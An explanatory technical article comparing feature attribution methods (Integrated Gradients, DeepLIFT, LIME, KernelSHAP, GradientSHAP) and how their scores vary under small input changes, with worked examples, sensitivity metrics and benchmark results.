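# Input sensitivity of feature attributions: why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients often vary less than LIME and GradientSHAP

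## How the attribution methods work

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part, or feature, of an input, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and a pixel's score should show how much it raised or lowered the model's output for the class in question. For a model that prices insurance, the features might be entries in a customer's credit record. People use attributions to debug models and to check important predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies attribution to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, so that a doctor can see whether the high-scoring pixels lie on the lesions.

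Attribution methods differ in how much their scores change when the input changes slightly. Researchers have often found that scores from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients change less than those from LIME and GradientSHAP, although several benchmarks show the opposite. Understanding either result requires knowing what each method calculates.

### Gradients, saturation and baselines

The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number, such as a classifier's score for "gazelle". An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$.

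A neural network computes $f(x)$ in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the vector of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, where each slope is how fast the output changes when only feature $i$ changes. Software computes all $d$ slopes in one backward pass, so the gradient takes little compute even for an image with millions of pixels. The pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply the slope of each step by the slopes of the steps that follow it.

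The simplest attribution method stops there and uses the gradient itself as the scores:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Some implementations take the absolute value, and a common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value $x_i$.

The trouble with the plain gradient shows up in a model with one feature, which Sundararajan and colleagues use as a counterexample and which will serve as the running example from here on:

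$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The model's output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for every larger $x$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the model's only feature, even though moving that feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so a further small change does nothing. The problem can arise even when the slope is not exactly zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the smooth function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Deleting features one at a time and watching the output does not always help either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes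 a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, in which either input alone is enough to saturate the output. Setting just one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so each looks irrelevant.

Saying that the feature "took the output from 0 to 1" assumes a starting point, $x = 0$. This starting point is the baseline, $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline is often a black picture for images, a vector of zeros in place of each word for text, and a row of average values for tabular data.

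The user has to choose the baseline, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects that choice to what it means for a feature to be missing. With a black baseline, black pixels count as missing. A method that multiplies by the difference between input and baseline then gives every black pixel a score of zero, which is a problem if the model has correctly recognised a black ball.

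With a baseline in hand one can ask that the scores add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. The running example has only one feature and the output rose by 1, so completeness requires that feature's score to be 1. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness because it gives a score of 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along that line, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature has travelled:

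$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ marks the position on the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the running example, the line goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, as completeness requires.

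The same holds for any network built from the usual components. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating the slope of $g$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the sum gives the total of the scores, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

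A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point of a line, so it averages the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more steps if the two disagree. For the running example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 200 steps give 0.99 (counting the slope at the kink as 0), and the error for a given number of steps is the same on every run.

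Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input.

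### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, deals with saturation in a single backward pass. It first runs both the baseline and the input through the network and records the value of every unit in each run. It then works backward as an ordinary gradient calculation would, except that it swaps infinitesimal slopes for ratios of finite differences, which Shrikumar and colleagues call multipliers. For a linear step the multiplier is just the weight. For a nonlinear step with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

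$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{y(z) - y(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

where $z$ is the value entering the unit when the network processes the input, $z^0$ is the corresponding value for the baseline, and $y$ is the nonlinear function. If $z$ and $z^0$ are almost equal, the ordinary gradient takes over, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Multiplying these ratios along each route through the network, and summing over routes, gives one multiplier per input feature. The feature's score is that multiplier times $x_i - x'_i$.

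The running example has three steps, and the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| | $x$ | $u = 1 - x$ | $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ | $f = 1 - r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The multipliers are −1 for the step from $x$ to $u$, ½ for the ReLU (−1 divided by −2), and −1 for the last step. Their product is ½, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1. An ordinary backward pass would use the slope of the ReLU at $u = -1$, which is 0, so the product would be 0.

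DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree here, and *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains why their results are often close. The paper proves that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to a normal backward pass in which each nonlinearity's slope is replaced by its average slope between baseline and input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages together. The results can differ because a product of averages does not generally equal the average of a product.

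Sundararajan and colleagues construct a case where they do. Take these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks return the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the left-hand network but 2 and −1 for the right-hand one. Each pair sums to 1, so completeness holds, but DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network implements the function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect.

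This may matter less in practice than in principle, because DeepLIFT was mostly a good approximation of Integrated Gradients on the tasks Ancona and colleagues tried, especially for simple models. The approximation was poor for recurrent networks whose units multiply one another's values, where DeepLIFT lost even completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues also offer RevealCancel, a more elaborate rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, but *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to the widely used attribution library Captum, lists only Rescale as supported.

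### LIME and KernelSHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without needing gradients. LIME changes the input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

It begins by replacing the raw features with ones a person can read. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME treats as one feature. A binary vector $z'$, or mask, records which of them are present. LIME then proceeds as follows:

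1. Draw $N$ random masks, each of which keeps some of the features and drops the rest.
2. Turn each mask into a real input $z$, by deleting the dropped words or greying out the dropped superpixels, and run the model on it.
3. Give each of these inputs a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x, z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
4. Fit a linear function $g$ of the masks that minimises the weighted squared error

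$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ features to have nonzero coefficients. They select these features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit. The user sets the width $\sigma$, which determines how near an input must be to count, and the number of masks $N$, which is 5,000 in one of their timing examples.

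LIME's attribution for the running example depends on how it perturbs the input. If dropping the feature means setting it to 0, the model outputs 1 with the feature and 0 without it, so the fitted coefficient is 1. If the perturbations are instead small shifts around $x = 2$, they all stay on the flat part of the function and the coefficient is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general objection that the neighbourhood LIME samples is not guaranteed to extend beyond the flat part.

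Nothing guarantees completeness either. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, trace that to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgement, and they derive different weights from game theory. Their starting point is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to features, it works like this. Start with every feature absent, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. In symbols,

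$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the others take baseline values. Many implementations instead use the average output over a set of background examples. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before feature $i$.

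Computing this directly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which for 20 features is already more than a million. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression gives the same answer if one removes the limit on the number of features and weights each mask with $k$ features present by

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}$$

KernelSHAP weights each mask by how many features it keeps. With four features, the weight is ¼ for masks that keep one feature, ⅛ for those that keep two, and ¼ for those that keep three. Almost-empty inputs therefore count as much as almost-complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to inputs closer to the original. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full masks, so the regression has to fit those two points exactly, which enforces completeness. In the running example, these two points alone determine the score, which is 1. With more than a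 handful of features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a random sample of masks.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide the same total differently even with a common baseline. One example is the function $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

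### GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad

Despite its name, GradientSHAP is much closer in its workings to Integrated Gradients than to KernelSHAP. It implements a formula called expected gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Their complaint about Integrated Gradients was its dependence on a single baseline. One remedy is to compute it for many baselines from the training data and average the results, but that multiplies an already considerable cost. Erion and colleagues instead draw the baseline and the position on the line at random, together:

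$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

$D$ is the distribution of baselines, and $U(0,1)$ means that every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To estimate the average, the software repeatedly draws a baseline, draws a point between that baseline and the input, runs a backward pass to get the gradient there, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between input and baseline. It then averages the results. Captum's version can also add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw, but adds none by default. It uses 5 draws by default, while the SHAP library's version uses 200.

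In the running example, with 0 as the only baseline, a draw on the rising half of the line gives 2 × 1 = 2 and a draw on the flat half gives 2 × 0 = 0. The average approaches 1 over many draws, but neither a single draw nor an average of five can equal 1. Completeness also holds only in the limit, with the average output over the baselines replacing $f(x')$.

Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough when penalising undesirable attributions during training, because the errors average out over the many training steps. Someone explaining a single prediction needs more draws to average out the errors.

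Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad to reduce the speckle in gradient maps of images. The method adds Gaussian noise to each of $n$ copies of the input and averages the plain gradients at those copies, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k)$ with $\epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$. It uses no baseline. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

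### Deterministic and randomised methods

GradientSHAP uses gradients, as do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists forward and backward passes for all three. The difference between methods that use gradients and methods that only query the model therefore doesn't explain why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behave differently from LIME and GradientSHAP.

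| Method | Work for one attribution | Backward passes | Random draws | Score at $x = 2$, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | one pass each way | yes | no | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | one pass each way per step | yes | no | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | two forward passes, one backward | yes | no | 1 |
| LIME | one forward pass per mask | no | yes | 1 if absence means 0 |
| KernelSHAP | one forward pass per mask and background example | no | usually | 1 |
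| GradientSHAP | one pass each way per draw | yes | yes | 1 on average |
| SmoothGrad | one pass each way per noisy copy | yes | yes | near 0 for small noise |

LIME and GradientSHAP use random draws, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients do not. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient are deterministic, so two runs on the same input and model return the same attribution. LIME, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad are randomised, and two runs on the same input will generally differ. How much they differ depends on the sampling budget, which is the number of masks, points or noisy copies used to compute one attribution. A randomised method's target attribution is the value it would return with an unlimited budget. Fixing the random seed makes the runs repeatable, but the scores still depend on the draws that seed produces.

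Whether a method is randomised can depend on how the user runs it. KernelSHAP on five features can evaluate all 32 masks, so it needs no sampling. Integrated Gradients becomes randomised if the user draws baselines at random. GradientSHAP with a single baseline and no added noise estimates the same integral as Integrated Gradients, but it evaluates the gradient at random points on the line between the baseline and the input instead of on an even grid.

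## What it means for an attribution to be input-sensitive

Input sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a function of two features whose gradient is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1). At the input (20, 11.9), the function returns 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the first feature. At (20, 12.1), it returns 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the second.

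Measuring such a jump requires choosing how much the input may change and how to compare the two attributions. Published studies differ on both, and these choices can change which method looks more stable.

### Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

Yeh and colleagues take the worst change within a fixed distance. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the attribution that a method returns for input $x$. Its max-sensitivity is

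$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

where the radius $r$ is the farthest the input may move, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a measure of a vector's length. The most familiar norm is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squares. For the two-feature function at (20, 11.9) with a radius of 0.2, the largest possible change is the jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Some studies report a typical change as well. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, also computes an average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over the perturbations it samples.

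An older measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who divide the change in the attribution by the distance the input moved:

$$L(x, r) = \sup_{0 < \|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

Here "sup" is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The measure is called the local Lipschitz estimate after Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola keep the measure local because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations.

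A short calculation links the two measures. For any $y$ within the radius,

$$\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\| = \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|} \cdot \|y - x\| \le L(x, r) \cdot r$$

because the ratio is at most $L$ and the distance is at most $r$. This holds for every such $y$, including the worst one, so

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) \le r \cdot L(x, r)$$

A small Lipschitz estimate therefore guarantees a small max-sensitivity, but a small max-sensitivity does not guarantee a small Lipschitz estimate, as the gradient of a ReLU network shows. The network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the boundary between two. In the running example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient is 1 below the kink at $x = 1$ and 0 above it. For an input a small distance $t$ above the kink, points just below the kink have a gradient that differs by 1 and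 are barely farther away than $t$, so the Lipschitz estimate is $1/t$. The estimate is 100 at $x = 1.01$ and 10,000 at $x = 1.0001$, and it is unbounded at the kink.

With a radius of 0.1, the max-sensitivity is 1 in all three cases. Yeh and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity stays finite whenever the scores are bounded. The gradient of a ReLU network is bounded because it takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece. A Lipschitz estimate for the plain gradient can thus depend mostly on how close the test input is to a kink.

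A weakness of max-sensitivity is that its value depends on the radius, and the meaning of the radius depends on how we measure distance. Yeh and colleagues use the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change in any single feature. A small limit on each feature can still allow a large overall change in the input. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and adding random noise of at most 0.02 to each moves the image by about 4.5 in Euclidean distance.

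### How normalisation changes the ranking

Attributions come on different scales. The plain gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, while Integrated Gradients scores are in units of output. Even for a single method, multiplying the model's output by 10 multiplies every score by 10 without changing which features matter. Comparing raw changes makes methods with smaller scores look less sensitive, so most studies rescale the attributions.

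The table shows the scores that three hypothetical methods give to three features before and after a small change in the input. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Method | Before | After | Length of change | Change divided by original length | Change after scaling both to length 1 | Spearman |
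|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 30, 60) | (22, 33, 66) | 7.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (2, 3, 6) | (3, 4, 10) | 4.24 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 1 |
| C | (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −1 |

C is the most stable and A the least when measured by raw change, but only because A's scores are so much larger. Dividing the change by the length of the original attribution makes A the most stable and B the least. Scaling the original and new attributions to length 1 before comparing them makes B more stable than C, since most of B's change was growth in overall size. C does as badly as possible when measured by rank order, since its least important feature became its most important even though its scores hardly moved.

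The function `sensitivity_max` in Captum computes the version that divides by the original length:

$$\max_{k} \frac{\|\Phi(x + \delta_k) - \Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

By default, Captum tries 10 perturbations $\delta_k$, each adding uniform random noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to every feature, according to its *Metrics* page. The source code shows that Captum divides by 1 instead if the original attribution is all zeros, but not if it is merely close to zero. In the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ from the previous section, the gradient is 0.034 at $x = 1$ and 0.056 at $x = 0.9$. The difference is only 0.022, but that is 65% of the original score at $x = 1$.

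Yeh and colleagues used a different procedure in their own experiments. They scaled every attribution to length 1 before comparing them, drew 50 random points, and set the radius to 0.1. If every score grows by half, this procedure gives a change of 0, whereas Captum's gives 0.5.

Other implementations normalise attributions differently. The benchmarking library attribench divides each attribution by its own largest absolute score. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, scales attributions to length 1 and then divides by the length of the perturbation, so its reported max-sensitivity is a Lipschitz ratio. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of image classifiers, takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, so a pixel whose score changes sign but not magnitude counts as unchanged. Max-sensitivity figures from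 two studies are comparable only if both used the same normalisation, radius and number of perturbations.

### Relative stability

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object to the Lipschitz estimate for a different reason. It assumes that a model behaves the same way on two nearby inputs. They argue that if the model processes the inputs differently, the explanation should differ too. They illustrate this with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. Some slightly perturbed points keep their predicted class, but their hidden-layer values resemble those of the other class.

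Their remedy is to compare the change in the attribution with a change in the model. All three of their measures have the form

$$\max_{y} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)}{\Phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x, y),\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division inside the norm works feature by feature, so the numerator collects the percentage change in every score. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator away from zero, and the subscript $p$ marks the choice of norm. The measures differ in $D$:

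- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input features.
- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the values of a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier later converts to probabilities. This version suits models whose internals are not accessible.

Higher values mean less stability, despite the metrics' names. Agarwal and colleagues prove that relative input stability is at most a constant times relative representation stability. The constant is larger when the hidden layer can change faster as the input changes. In their experiments, this upper bound was on average 233% higher than the measured value.

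Because the numerator uses percentage changes, a tiny change in a near-zero score can make it large. If an attribution goes from (1, 0.001) to (1, 0.003), the second score rises by 200% and the numerator is 2, while Captum's measure would give 0.002. The percentage is undefined for a score of exactly 0, which is common in image attributions, for instance where both the pixel and the baseline are black. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on three tabular datasets, where scores of exactly 0 are less of a problem.

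### Similarity measures for images

In image studies, researchers often care less about the size of the change than about whether two attribution maps look alike or highlight the same places. According to *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), these studies commonly compare feature rankings using top-$k$ overlap, Spearman's correlation, or Kendall's $\tau$, which is based on how many pairs of features keep their order. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) combines three measures, with higher values meaning more stability on each.

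The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window, here 11 by 11 pixels, over both maps and compares the average, the spread and the pattern of the scores inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_1 m_2 + a}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + a} \times \frac{2 v_{12} + b}{v_1 + v_2 + b}$$

The first fraction compares the average scores in the window, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The second compares spread and pattern, using the variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the covariance $v_{12}$, which is high when the two maps rise and fall together. The small constants $a$ and $b$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps get a value of 1. Because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, increasing all the scores uniformly has no effect.

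Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and ignores location. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving. On this scale, 0.5 means the two rankings are uncorrelated, and 0.6 is a correlation of only 0.2.

The top-$k$ overlap looks only at the highest scores. It divides the number of entries that are in both top-$k$ lists by the number that are in at least one:

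$$J_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(A_2)|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(A_1) \cup \mathrm{top}_k(A_2)|}$$

Two lists of 100 that share 50 entries score 50/150, or 0.33. With $k = 100$ and 150,528 entries in a map, the measure uses only the top 0.07% of entries.

These measures can rank methods in opposite orders. On ImageNet photographs, LIME had less than half the SSIM of Integrated Gradients (0.34 against 0.71) but a slightly higher top-100 overlap (0.07 against 0.06). The difference in overlap may mean little, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. With about 100 superpixels per image, an average one covers some 1,500 entries. The top 100 will usually come from a single superpixel, so the overlap depends on how the software breaks ties.

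### Random and optimised search

It is impossible to check every input within the radius, so both Captum and Yeh et al. draw random perturbations and keep the largest change they find. This estimate can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, which is why *FRInGe* describes its score as an approximation and not a worst-case bound.

In the running example, at $x = 1.09$ with a radius of 0.1, the input can range from 0.99 to 1.19. The gradient changes only below 1, which is 5% of that range. The true max-sensitivity is 1, but a random search returns 0 unless at least one draw falls below 1. The search misses that region 86% of the time with the 3 draws per image that *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses, 60% with Captum's 10, and 8% with the 50 used by Yeh and colleagues. Quantus, another evaluation library, draws 200 perturbations by default, though from Gaussian noise.

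Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search more deliberately, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses where to look next based on the results of earlier tries. They let each feature change by up to 0.1. For one photograph of a dog, they found a nearly indistinguishable image whose gradient map was drastically different, although the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

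The search allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A search with fewer evaluations tends to find a smaller maximum, so this setup should understate the sensitivity of LIME and SHAP. Seed noise, the difference between two runs on the same input, has the opposite effect, because a search for the largest change will select the random draws that make the change look largest.

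If the attribution is differentiable, the search can use its gradient to find larger changes. For a gradient-based attribution this requires second derivatives of the model, which is why *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls such evaluation computationally expensive. The paper measures the largest change in the attribution's direction and ignores its length, because people usually normalise attribution maps before viewing them.

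A low score under random noise is good evidence that ordinary noise will not change an attribution much, but it does little to rule out rare perturbations that change it a lot, which someone trying to manipulate the explanation would look for.

Categorical data, such as the criminal records in the COMPAS dataset, cannot change by small amounts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each record with nearby real test records instead of artificially perturbed ones.

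### Keeping only unchanged predictions

A perturbation can change the model's predicted class as well as the attribution. If the software always explains the predicted class, it might explain "cat" for the original input and "dog" for the perturbed one, and a large difference between those attributions is not a flaw in the method. Some studies avoid this by fixing the class in advance, but the model may still process the perturbed input differently.

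Many researchers therefore keep only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues include this condition in their definitions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say they want changes too subtle to affect the prediction much, but their formula does not enforce this. Quantus offers the same-class condition as an option that is off by default.

The filter can remove a lot of data. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that Gaussian noise preserved the predicted class in 34.5% of cases on average, while a sideways shift of 20 pixels preserved it in only 0.1%. These rates are partly due to their choice of models, which they did not fine-tune for two of the three image datasets. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because they report an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all five perturbations, but the highest rates they list for each perturbation have an average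 of only 41%.

Filtering also changes which inputs enter the average. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions.ipynb* computes the average sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on 32 photographs and displays the scores of 20. The filter discards 8 of those 20, mostly ones with low scores, so the average of the displayed scores rises from 0.0064 to 0.0074. A study that filters should report how many inputs remain and compare methods on the same inputs.

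Requiring only that the top class stay the same is a loose condition. A classifier's confidence can fall from 95% to 40% while its top class stays the same, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their filter lets such cases through. A stricter definition, which *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites, requires attributions to be stable only under small changes to unimportant features. This is difficult to apply because the attribution is meant to identify which features are unimportant in the first place.

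### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

Four other ideas in the literature have similar names, and for some of them a strong response is the desired result.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the two Sensitivity axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. The main axiom, as Sarpong and Commey word it, requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction. The other requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. Neither concerns small changes to the input. In the running example, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and stays 0 for any small change, so its max-sensitivity is 0, the best possible value, but it violates the main axiom.

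Sensitivity-n, a test from Ancona and colleagues, measures faithfulness. It removes a set of $n$ features by setting them to a baseline and records how much the output changes. It repeats this for many sets and computes the correlation between the output change and the sum of the removed features' scores. A high correlation indicates that the scores are faithful. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure generalises this test.

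Sensitivity to hyperparameters is how much the attribution changes when the user keeps the input fixed and changes a setting, such as LIME's kernel width or the baseline. An attribution can change a lot with a setting, as Integrated Gradients did with the baseline in the model $x_1 x_2$, and still vary smoothly with the input.

Randomisation tests measure sensitivity to the model's weights. They replace some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and compute the attribution again. The attribution should change, because one that looks the same for a randomised network cannot depend much on what the network learned.

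## What comparisons of the methods have found

Studies have not consistently found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients vary less than LIME and GradientSHAP. Results differ most for LIME, which ranks near the bottom of some benchmarks and ahead of both deterministic methods (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) in others. How GradientSHAP compares with these two methods depends mostly on the measure used. The most consistent finding is that DeepLIFT tends to be slightly more sensitive than Integrated Gradients.

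### Early results, 2018 to 2024

An early source of the claim is a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who measured stability with the local Lipschitz estimate. They found that methods that perturb the input and query the model, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient-based ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, LIME was the least stable.

The shorter search for LIME should have understated its sensitivity. However, variation between random seeds may have inflated the measured sensitivity, so part of LIME's poor result may come from its own sampling.

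A year later, Yeh and colleagues found the opposite order for KernelSHAP, which was less sensitive than Integrated Gradients. Its max-sensitivity was 0.35 on MNIST, against 0.47 for Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it was 0.93 against 1.08. Because they scaled every attribution to length 1, these numbers can be converted to angles. The worst change they found turned a typical KernelSHAP attribution by about 20 degrees on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10, and a typical Integrated Gradients attribution by about 27 and 65. KernelSHAP normally uses random sampling too, so random sampling does not by itself make a method more sensitive than a deterministic one.

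On tabular data the differences can be very small. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compared attribution methods on about 50 tabular datasets and printed detailed results for one of them, Diamonds, which has nine features and about 43,000 rows. They trained a small neural network to predict a number from those features, explained 1,000 test rows, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The mean sensitivities, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

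| Method | Sensitivity × 100 | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.068 | 0.001 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.069 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.073 | 0.002 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.001 |

LIME ranks last, consistent with the claim, but is only 12% above Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT is closer to LIME than to Integrated Gradients, and KernelSHAP is equal to Integrated Gradients. The only large gap is between the plain gradient and all the other methods.

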